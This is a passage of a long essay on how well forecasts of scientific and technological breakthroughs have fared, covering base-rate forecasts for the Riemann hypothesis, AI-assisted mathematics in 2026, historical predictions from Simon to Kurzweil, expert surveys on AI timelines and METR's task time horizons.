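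Five years earlier, Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis* gave two constant-rate forecasts for this problem. One assumed that effort had grown by 2% a year since 1859, which makes all past effort equal to about 50 years of work at the 2021 level. If one success takes about 50 such years on average, the median date is 2056. The other used the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which were announced in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2021, so Laplace's rule gives each remaining problem, including this one, a 1.34% chance a year and a median date of 2073.

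A proof in 2026 doesn't refute either forecast. Its chance was about 10% under one and 7% under the other, and events with such odds happen often. But OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If each of six problems has a 1.34% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more solutions that year is about 1 in 400. Picking the most striking year afterwards exaggerates the surprise, since the chance of at least one such year between 2000 and 2026 is nearer 7%.

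Results on less famous problems are better evidence that the rate changed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes as solutions to open problems or significant progress on them. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them within weeks. By comparison, a problem with a half-life of 100 years has a 7% chance of being solved in a decade. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose the problems and not every result is a full solution. But Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the release covered 90 of the problems on one list of the 500 most important, where the old rate would have produced three or four solutions a year.

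Nearly all of these results came from one model, so they were not independent. Adding more problems to a forecast does not protect it against such a shock.

A constant rate per unit of effort might still have held. As the title of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* suggests, few people had been working directly on the Riemann hypothesis, so AI could multiply the effort very quickly. If the rate was one success per 50 years of work at the 2021 level, and 2026 alone saw 50 times as much work as 2021, the chance of a proof that year would be 63%. But nobody knows how many years of a mathematician's work Claude's calculations equalled, and a forecaster who chooses that number after seeing the proof can make almost any rate look constant.

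The proof also fits the idea that discoveries come when their ingredients exist. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, starting on the day of OpenAI's October release, which included a partial result on the same hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline also begins with one of OpenAI's announcements that day. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready and has problems. If his proof works, the hypothesis was already within human reach, and AI brought the proof forward by less than the old forecasts suggest.

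The Navier–Stokes result looks like another simultaneous discovery, but the two teams may not have worked independently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The same doubt applies to some of the older cases on Merton's list, whose discoverers may have heard the same rumours.

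### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The signs of a faster pace were public. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025, when AI models did well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By April 2026 models had solved more than half of First Proof, a set of research problems. In May OpenAI resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in July Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture.

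Forecasters noticed, but they moved their dates too slowly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Metaculus community's median date for settling the hypothesis was 2067 in 2021, in the 2040s by July 2026, and 2035 just before the proof. He points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but he doubts that they were anywhere near 2026. Someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, and it answered 0.05%, about a third of what the constant rate of 1.34% a year implies.

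Experts whose forecasts were scored had the same trouble. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reported that a large panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030 at about 20%, the median for both experts and superforecasters. A solution counted only once the Clay Institute had accepted it, at least two years after publication, which left about three years to find one. At the past rate of solutions, the chance that anyone would solve one of the six remaining problems in three years was 21%, so the panel's median allowed for little or no acceleration.

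One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, said 40%. He considered the slow historical rate but gave most weight to a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. A rival company solved one about 20 months after the remark, so a report from someone with inside knowledge of the research turned out to be more useful than the historical rate.

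An expert can know roughly what a discovery will require without knowing how soon it will come. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. That fits Alpöge's description of combining "two quite different ideas". But 35 days before the announcement, Tao suggested that a proof might come in about 2050.

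A few people did much better on the date. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and won. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote a scenario in which the hypothesis was proved on 21 November, the day the Lean community certified the actual proof. That match looks like luck, because the same scenario had Gödel's theorem being refuted in February 2027.

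A careful forecaster in the summer of 2026 could have seen that the rate was rising and given much higher odds on some famous problem falling within a year. Success on Olympiad questions and Erdős problems showed that models were improving, but without a scale of difficulty, nobody could say how far they were from solving the Riemann hypothesis. After the proof, forecasters may have overcorrected. On one prediction market, the implied chance of P versus NP being settled before 2028 rose from about 5% one week to over 50% the next, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

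### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a complete record of attempts on a fixed list of problems, including the failures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said which of its 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. If the success rate per unit of effort were constant, running the same model again on the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems, with as much computing power as before, would solve about 9% of them, or some 340, nearly as many as the first time. If the second run solved almost none, the first had already solved nearly everything that model could, and further progress would depend on better models. Forecasters would then need to predict those models instead of extrapolating the count of solved problems.

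Forecasts of the total number of discoveries would test the two sides' claims more directly. The prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses the open problems on Wikipedia's list in August 2025. At the AI Impacts rate, mathematicians would solve fewer than one of them a year. Forecasters could publish ranges for the number solved in each of the next five years, together with the measures they rely on, such as computing power or scores on graded problems. If forecasts based on those measures matched the yearly counts, including any sudden jump or slowdown, the pace would be foreseeable even though the proofs were not. If the counts kept changing sharply in ways the forecasts missed, the critics would be right about mathematics, at least over that period.

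Other sciences have no such lists, and their effort and output usually rise together, so it is hard to tell whether one causes the other. It would help to study cases where effort changed for outside reasons, such as when a war took researchers away or parliament cut a budget. If progress slowed in proportion, a forecaster could reasonably predict the pace from the budget. If progress continued at the same pace, something other than effort must have been keeping it steady.

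## What the record of promised breakthroughs shows

People have predicted dates for future inventions for well over a century, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics point to thinking machines and fusion power, which experts have repeatedly expected within a couple of decades. Defenders can point to inventions that experts dismissed shortly before somebody made them. Both kinds of error are easy to find, so a fair test has to use forecasts that were not chosen for being famous.

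### Machines that would match people within a decade

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of a speech Simon gave in November 1957, contains four forecasts for the next ten years.

| Forecast for the next ten years | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
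| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a 60-year-old problem in algebra, in 1996, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved a far more famous result, the Riemann hypothesis |
| A computer will write music that critics consider valuable | In 1997 an American audience mistook a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing, but critics still disagree about the value of such music |
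| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Most psychologists still state their theories in words |

The chess forecast came true almost thirty years late. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level. That year the British chess master David Levy bet a group of AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. Simon and Newell predicted what computers would do much more accurately than when they would do it. They also expected that in a "visible future" computers would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. The economist Timothy Taylor thought that future was still some distance away in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020), though AI has come much closer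 to it since.

In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine existed by 1978. In 2026 AI models do many kinds of intellectual work better than an average person, though people disagree about whether that amounts to general intelligence.

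Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of today's AI possible, gave a similar deadline in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto, because AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI can now match radiologists at spotting some conditions, and many hospitals use it. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and the ten years ended in November 2026 with radiologists still in demand. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, so a machine can read scans well without replacing them.

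### Self-driving cars and fusion power

One modest forecast about self-driving cars was roughly right, while forecasts of mass use were wrong by many years. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering rides to selected families in Phoenix, at first with a safety driver at the wheel. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in October 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. According to *Futurist predictions*, by the software engineer Dan Luu, Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by 2010 and had them everywhere by 2019. In 2026 Waymo carries paying passengers in several American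 cities with nobody at the wheel.

People have waited longer for fusion power. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 lasers at an American laboratory delivered 2.05 megajoules to fusion fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 from the grid. The builders of ITER, an international test reactor in France, once hoped to switch it on in 2016 and now plan to run it on its full fuel mix in 2039. As of 2026, no fusion power station supplies electricity.

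In 1976, American planners projected a demonstration fusion reactor by about 1990 under the most generous budget they considered, and no reactor at all if spending stayed at its existing level. Spending later fell below that level, so the lack of a reactor neither refutes their projection nor shows that the larger budget would have been enough.

### Impossible until somebody did it

On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might develop a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Wilbur Wright, who was working on the problem and knew more about it than almost anyone alive, had also been too pessimistic. He recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

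In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, firing particles at atoms one by one, which used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*, was annoyed by it, and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. A team in Chicago started the first one in a reactor in December 1942. Rutherford's forecast failed because it left out an idea that nobody had yet had, which is the reason Popper would have expected. It was also partly self-defeating, since it helped provoke that idea.

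People have dismissed commercial products in the same way. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones and computers as technologies whose success sometimes surprised even their inventors and promoters. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining a significant market share. Apple now sells about a fifth of the world's smartphones.

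### Why the famous cases can't settle it

A list of famous failures can't show how often forecasters fail. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 predictions and get half right. If people remember one failure in ten but only one success in a hundred, they will remember 50 failures and 5 successes and conclude that forecasters are right 9% of the time. Publicity can also make forecasters look better than they are. As Luu observes, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

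People who expect a breakthrough soon are also more likely to say so in public than those who think it is a century away, because they may have an opinion worth printing, a product to sell or a grant to win. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such effects make the median public forecast of human-level AI less than a decade earlier than the median in surveys. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* adds that people who expect a field to succeed soon are more likely to join it, so its experts may lean towards early dates even when they are sincere. The median forecast from people working specifically on human-level AI was about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers.

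The early promises about AI that people remember came from a small and unusually hopeful group. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains only six public predictions from before 1980, and their timelines were probably shorter than those of later predictions. But in 1972, two years after the *Life* article, the British researcher Donald Michie asked more than sixty computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Hardly any said five or ten years, and most said fifty or more.

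Historians can reduce this bias by collecting forecasts systematically. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened, and judged that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, so routinely dismissing new technology would have been no safer than routinely believing in it.

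### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from a range of scientific fields judge the list. According to Luke Muehlhauser (2017), each judge rated every item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet. About 45% of the items had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

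The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. The lowest went to human hibernation (for hours or months), mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers several readings of this remark and concludes that they probably expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive. They also printed a shorter list of "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the hundred likelier than that. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score would be

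0.45 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.45.

That is worse than the 0.25 you would get by always saying 50%. But the list may have been useful. Picking 45 real innovations from everything people in 1967 could imagine might have taken considerable skill. Nobody asked other experts at the time, so there is nothing to compare the list with.

Albright's most important finding is that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to computing's steadily falling cost and rising capability, which were already visible in 1967. Cheaper computers also let more people experiment with them, and their inventions created demand for better computers.

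But visible trends can also mislead forecasters. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that someone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened. Their forecast would have been too low only in electronics. Airliners roughly doubled their cruising speed during the 1950s but have hardly become faster since. A forecaster in 1967 therefore needed some way to tell which trends would last. Albright's loop of falling costs and wider experimentation is one candidate, since few people can experiment with airliners, but he proposed it after seeing which trends had lasted.

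### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

In 2013, S. R. Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues published one of the most detailed retrospective studies of forecasts. They took forecasts that named a year for some technical event, and counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. An event forecast for ten years ahead could therefore come up to three years early or late. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the permitted error grew with the horizon.

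The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins to study long-range forecasts, and published its reservations about the study in 2019. Mullins's 2018 study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which can give odd verdicts. One forecast in the study, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong about 2000. But the level passed 380 in about 2005, and an error of five years is well within 30% of the 28-year horizon, so the forecast would pass as a prediction of a date. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though it thinks other researchers could score the collected forecasts in better ways.

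Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favourable result. They took 81 statements about ground warfare around 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each statement was true, giving partial credit for some. A technology counted if anyone in any developed country had tested a complete working system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

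Most of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from the scoring. Suppose someone in 1995 forecasts a guided mortar round for 2020, and an army fields one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the weapon existed by 2020. The 2013 rule would count it as a failure because the weapon came 15 years early and the rule allows an error of only seven and a half. The 2013 study measures whether people can date an event, while the military study measures whether they can name technologies that will exist by a given date. Naming the technologies is easier, and it may be more useful to an army planning its research.

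The military study's method is also lenient in other ways. Kott and Perconti removed vague statements and turned cautious ones ("it is possible, if research succeeds") into plain assertions. The judges assessed the forecasts in 2018, two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti also give a higher figure, 89%, for statements that pointed to a promising direction of research where work continues. Bhabha's forecast of fusion power would count as a success by that measure.

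Like Albright, they found a large difference between fields. Forecasts about sensors, communications, command and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that hit targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. Part of this low score may come from disagreement among the forecasters, because contradictory forecasts cannot all be right. One forecaster said that no aircraft would carry laser weapons or electromagnetic guns, while others said that aircraft would carry both.

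These results don't account for technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation of their study, and one common in the field. Because only the predictions that were made are scored, a forecaster who correctly names ten inventions but misses the one that decides a war still gets a perfect score.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They collected 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single date. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed had similar waiting times, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. They also rejected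 the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, because only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model, so several people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

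Armstrong's revised analysis still found clustering, but it was weaker, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working on human-level AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. So the joke describes a common prediction but not most predictions, and it fits other AI researchers less well than futurists and people working on human-level AI.

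A forecaster can say for life that a breakthrough is twenty years away without contradicting themselves. If the breakthrough has a constant 3.4% chance of happening each year until it occurs, the median wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years after a decade without success. But the forecaster would be wrong to keep believing in that rate as the failures accumulated, or to present an even chance within twenty years as a promise.

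Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from progress by "insight", which takes a new idea. They think people can predict grind fairly well, as project managers do, but can hardly predict when an insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, will come. They think most arguments that AI will arrive once computers are fast enough assume, without giving a reason, that building AI is a matter of grind. To score old forecasts by this distinction, someone must first decide which kind of progress each invention needed, and that is often clear only afterwards.

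### Science fiction writers, futurists and specialists

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work because these writers were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or unclear. It also rated each one from 1, for what everyone already knew, to 5, for what no existing trend suggested. The table gives the share correct for predictions at least 30 years ahead, excluding unclear ones, with the number of predictions in brackets.

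| Author | All | Technical capabilities only | Difficult (rated 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (52) | 73% (15) | 48% (21) |
| Clarke | 47% (277) | 51% (167) | 58% (24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (60) | 41% (34) | 6% (17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1960 Clarke thought that factories running on cheap fusion power might be extracting metals from seawater by the end of the century. Heinlein predicted in one place that the common cold would still have no cure and in another that medicine would conquer it.

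Karnofsky considers the three records mediocre overall but far from hopeless. He had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in showing that long-range forecasts deserve attention. If unclear cases count as failures, the scores drop to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score one of Asimov's articles by similar rules. The model picked out ten of the predictions Arb had scored and gave seven of them the same score.

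Luu took people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions more strictly. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly been too vague to score. An admirer of Kurzweil had claimed 86% accuracy for the same list that Luu scored at 7%. Other evaluations that Karnofsky cites fall between these figures. Among the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, they found about as many true or partly true as false or partly false. Among those for 2019, they found almost three times as many false as true. Luu objects that a partly true prediction is false as written. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports that its author and colleagues scored their own forecasts at about 67%.

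For comparison, Luu looked at people who knew their subject in detail. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine predictions about software in 2004 and got about half right. In internal memos in the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders foresaw how the web browser could become more important than any operating system. Luu thinks such people succeed because they understand how their subject works and study their own mistakes, while futurists apply one big idea to everything. Tetlock found something similar among political experts.

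This comparison is weaker than it looks. Luu chose the successful predictors from memory, knowing they had done well, and says this may introduce bias. Yegge's predictions mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and those in Microsoft's memos had no dates. Ballmer dismissed the iPhone despite having years of experience and access to Microsoft's research. In Wise's broader sample, accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject.

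### Which kinds of claim fared better

The clearest pattern is that forecasts did better in some fields than in others. Albright's panel and the Army's judges used different forecasts, periods and scoring rules, but both found that forecasts about handling information did much better than forecasts about moving or destroying things. Computing had a cost trend that lasted for decades, so the finding supports extrapolation where such a trend exists, but it provides little evidence about discoveries without one.

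People also predict more accurately what machines will be able to do than how society will use them. In Arb's figures, the three writers' combined accuracy was 51% on technical capabilities and 35% on everything else, mostly technology's effects on the economy and culture. Wise found the same difference in American predictions from before 1940. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists fits the pattern, as does the gap between Waymo's first passengers and Musk's million robotaxis.

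The effect of a forecast's horizon on its accuracy is less certain. The drop from 38% to 14% in the 2013 study is large, but forecasts in that study had to give a fairly exact date to count as correct, and forecasters of distant events may care more about the direction. High scores at long horizons, such as the Army's 76%, come from studies in which any arrival before the deadline counts as correct. A 1981 study of mental health care in the United States got 13 of 18 thirty-year forecasts right, but half of those were forecasts that something would not happen. It would be reasonable to trust a long forecast more as a list of things worth preparing for than as a timetable.

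It is harder to tell how vague forecasts fit into the record, because most studies leave them out. In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they would have to be. Even his examples of precise forecasts can be ambiguous. One from 1977 was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New cars sold that year averaged about 28 in official tests, but all the cars on the road averaged about 22.

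Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely gave probabilities and rarely had much reason to be accurate, and that their methods were almost never compared with others on the same questions. He knew of very few studies that could show which methods had produced better forecasts. Luu's preference for specialists and Albright's preference for lasting trends are therefore reasonable hypotheses, but neither has been properly tested on long-range forecasts.

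### What record would discredit or vindicate forecasting

A convincing record would include every forecast, registered before anyone knew the outcome, with a probability and clear conditions for success. It would compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the latest trend or using the past frequency of similar events. If forecasters did no better than the rule on hundreds of questions from many fields, their judgement would add nothing. If they beat it when forecasting ten or twenty years ahead, a list of famous failures would no longer be a good reason to ignore them.

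Luck can dominate the results of a short list of predictions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent events, the share that happen will typically differ from 70% by about 10 percentage points. With 500 events, the typical difference falls to 2 points. Yegge's nine predictions are far too few to measure skill, and even Kahn and Wiener's hundred are less informative than they seem if many depended on the same advances.

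The test should also include surprises. An independent panel could list the most important inventions of the previous twenty years, and researchers could check how many the forecasters had mentioned at the start of that period. This would identify forecasters who make only safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan is an example. By Luu's account, he won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's unrealistic claims. Such a record shows good judgement about what won't happen soon, but it gives little warning of a breakthrough.

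A run of missed deadlines can be enough to discredit some forecasts. Suppose someone had said in 1955, 1975 and 1995 that fusion power had an 80% chance of arriving within twenty years. If those odds were right, the chance of three misses in a row was 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the misses would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If the forecaster had said 30% each time, the chance would have been 0.7³, or 34%, and the same misses would be very weak evidence of overconfidence.

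## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

AI progress since 2020 is a better test of forecasting than fusion power. Expert panels, people who extend trends and people who build models of research have all published forecasts about AI for specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. But AI is only one technology, and a forecaster who misjudged how fast it would progress overall would have been wrong on many questions at once.

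### Surveys and tournaments

Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's data, has also led the largest surveys of AI researchers. She and her colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

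The 2,778 researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

Some narrower forecasts can already be checked. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. In 2023, the median forecast was that AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents solved one within three. However, the 2016 respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, which was too early. As in Albright's study of forecasts from 1967, progress was faster in handling information than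 in handling objects.

People with good forecasting records also underestimated AI. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. The institute later scored the forecasts on four questions about AI whose outcomes were known by summer 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each question.

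| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems from two companies reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast for this had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030. The experts did clearly better on the logarithmic score, with 2.5 against the superforecasters' 3.8 (lower is better). This score suits such unlikely events better than the Brier score does.

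The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so these are not four independent failures. Both groups expected faster progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable power and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. That works well for elections and coups, but it may have misled them about a field where progress was accelerating.

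Since 2025 the institute has surveyed a standing panel of several hundred experts. The panel gave a one-in-five chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and that estimate now also looks too low.

For 2025, forecasters instead overestimated progress on a programming test and underestimated how much the leading AI companies would earn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives some of the results. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the best model reached 81%. They expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned.

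The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so the grades can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

### METR's time horizons

People who wanted to extrapolate AI's abilities needed a quantity that would keep its meaning as models improved, because models quickly reach the top of ordinary tests. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, proposed one in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

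chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's task time horizon, the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter.

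The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about an hour for the best public model in March 2025. Over that period it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues noticed that growth might have sped up. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gave doubling times of seven months over the long run and possibly four months in 2024.

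We can now check these two rates. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every d months, it should be 2^(20/d) hours after 20 months.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the rate since 2019 | 7 hours |
| 5.5 months, the fast end of the interval | 13 hours |
| 4 months, the possible rate in 2024 | 32 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months since March 2025. The four-month forecast was close to the actual figure. The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, and even the fast end of its interval gave less than half the actual figure.

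The interval was too narrow because it covered only uncertainty from the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs, whereas the random-walk formula for costs also allows for future shocks. In early 2025, a forecaster had to decide whether about a year of faster growth was a structural break or temporary. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts had improved with more years of data, which would have favoured using the long record, but that was the wrong choice here.

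### Why the task sets are not strictly comparable

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the result. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and switched to different testing software (METR, 2026). The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the new set of tasks and random variation between runs, and only slightly to the software. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

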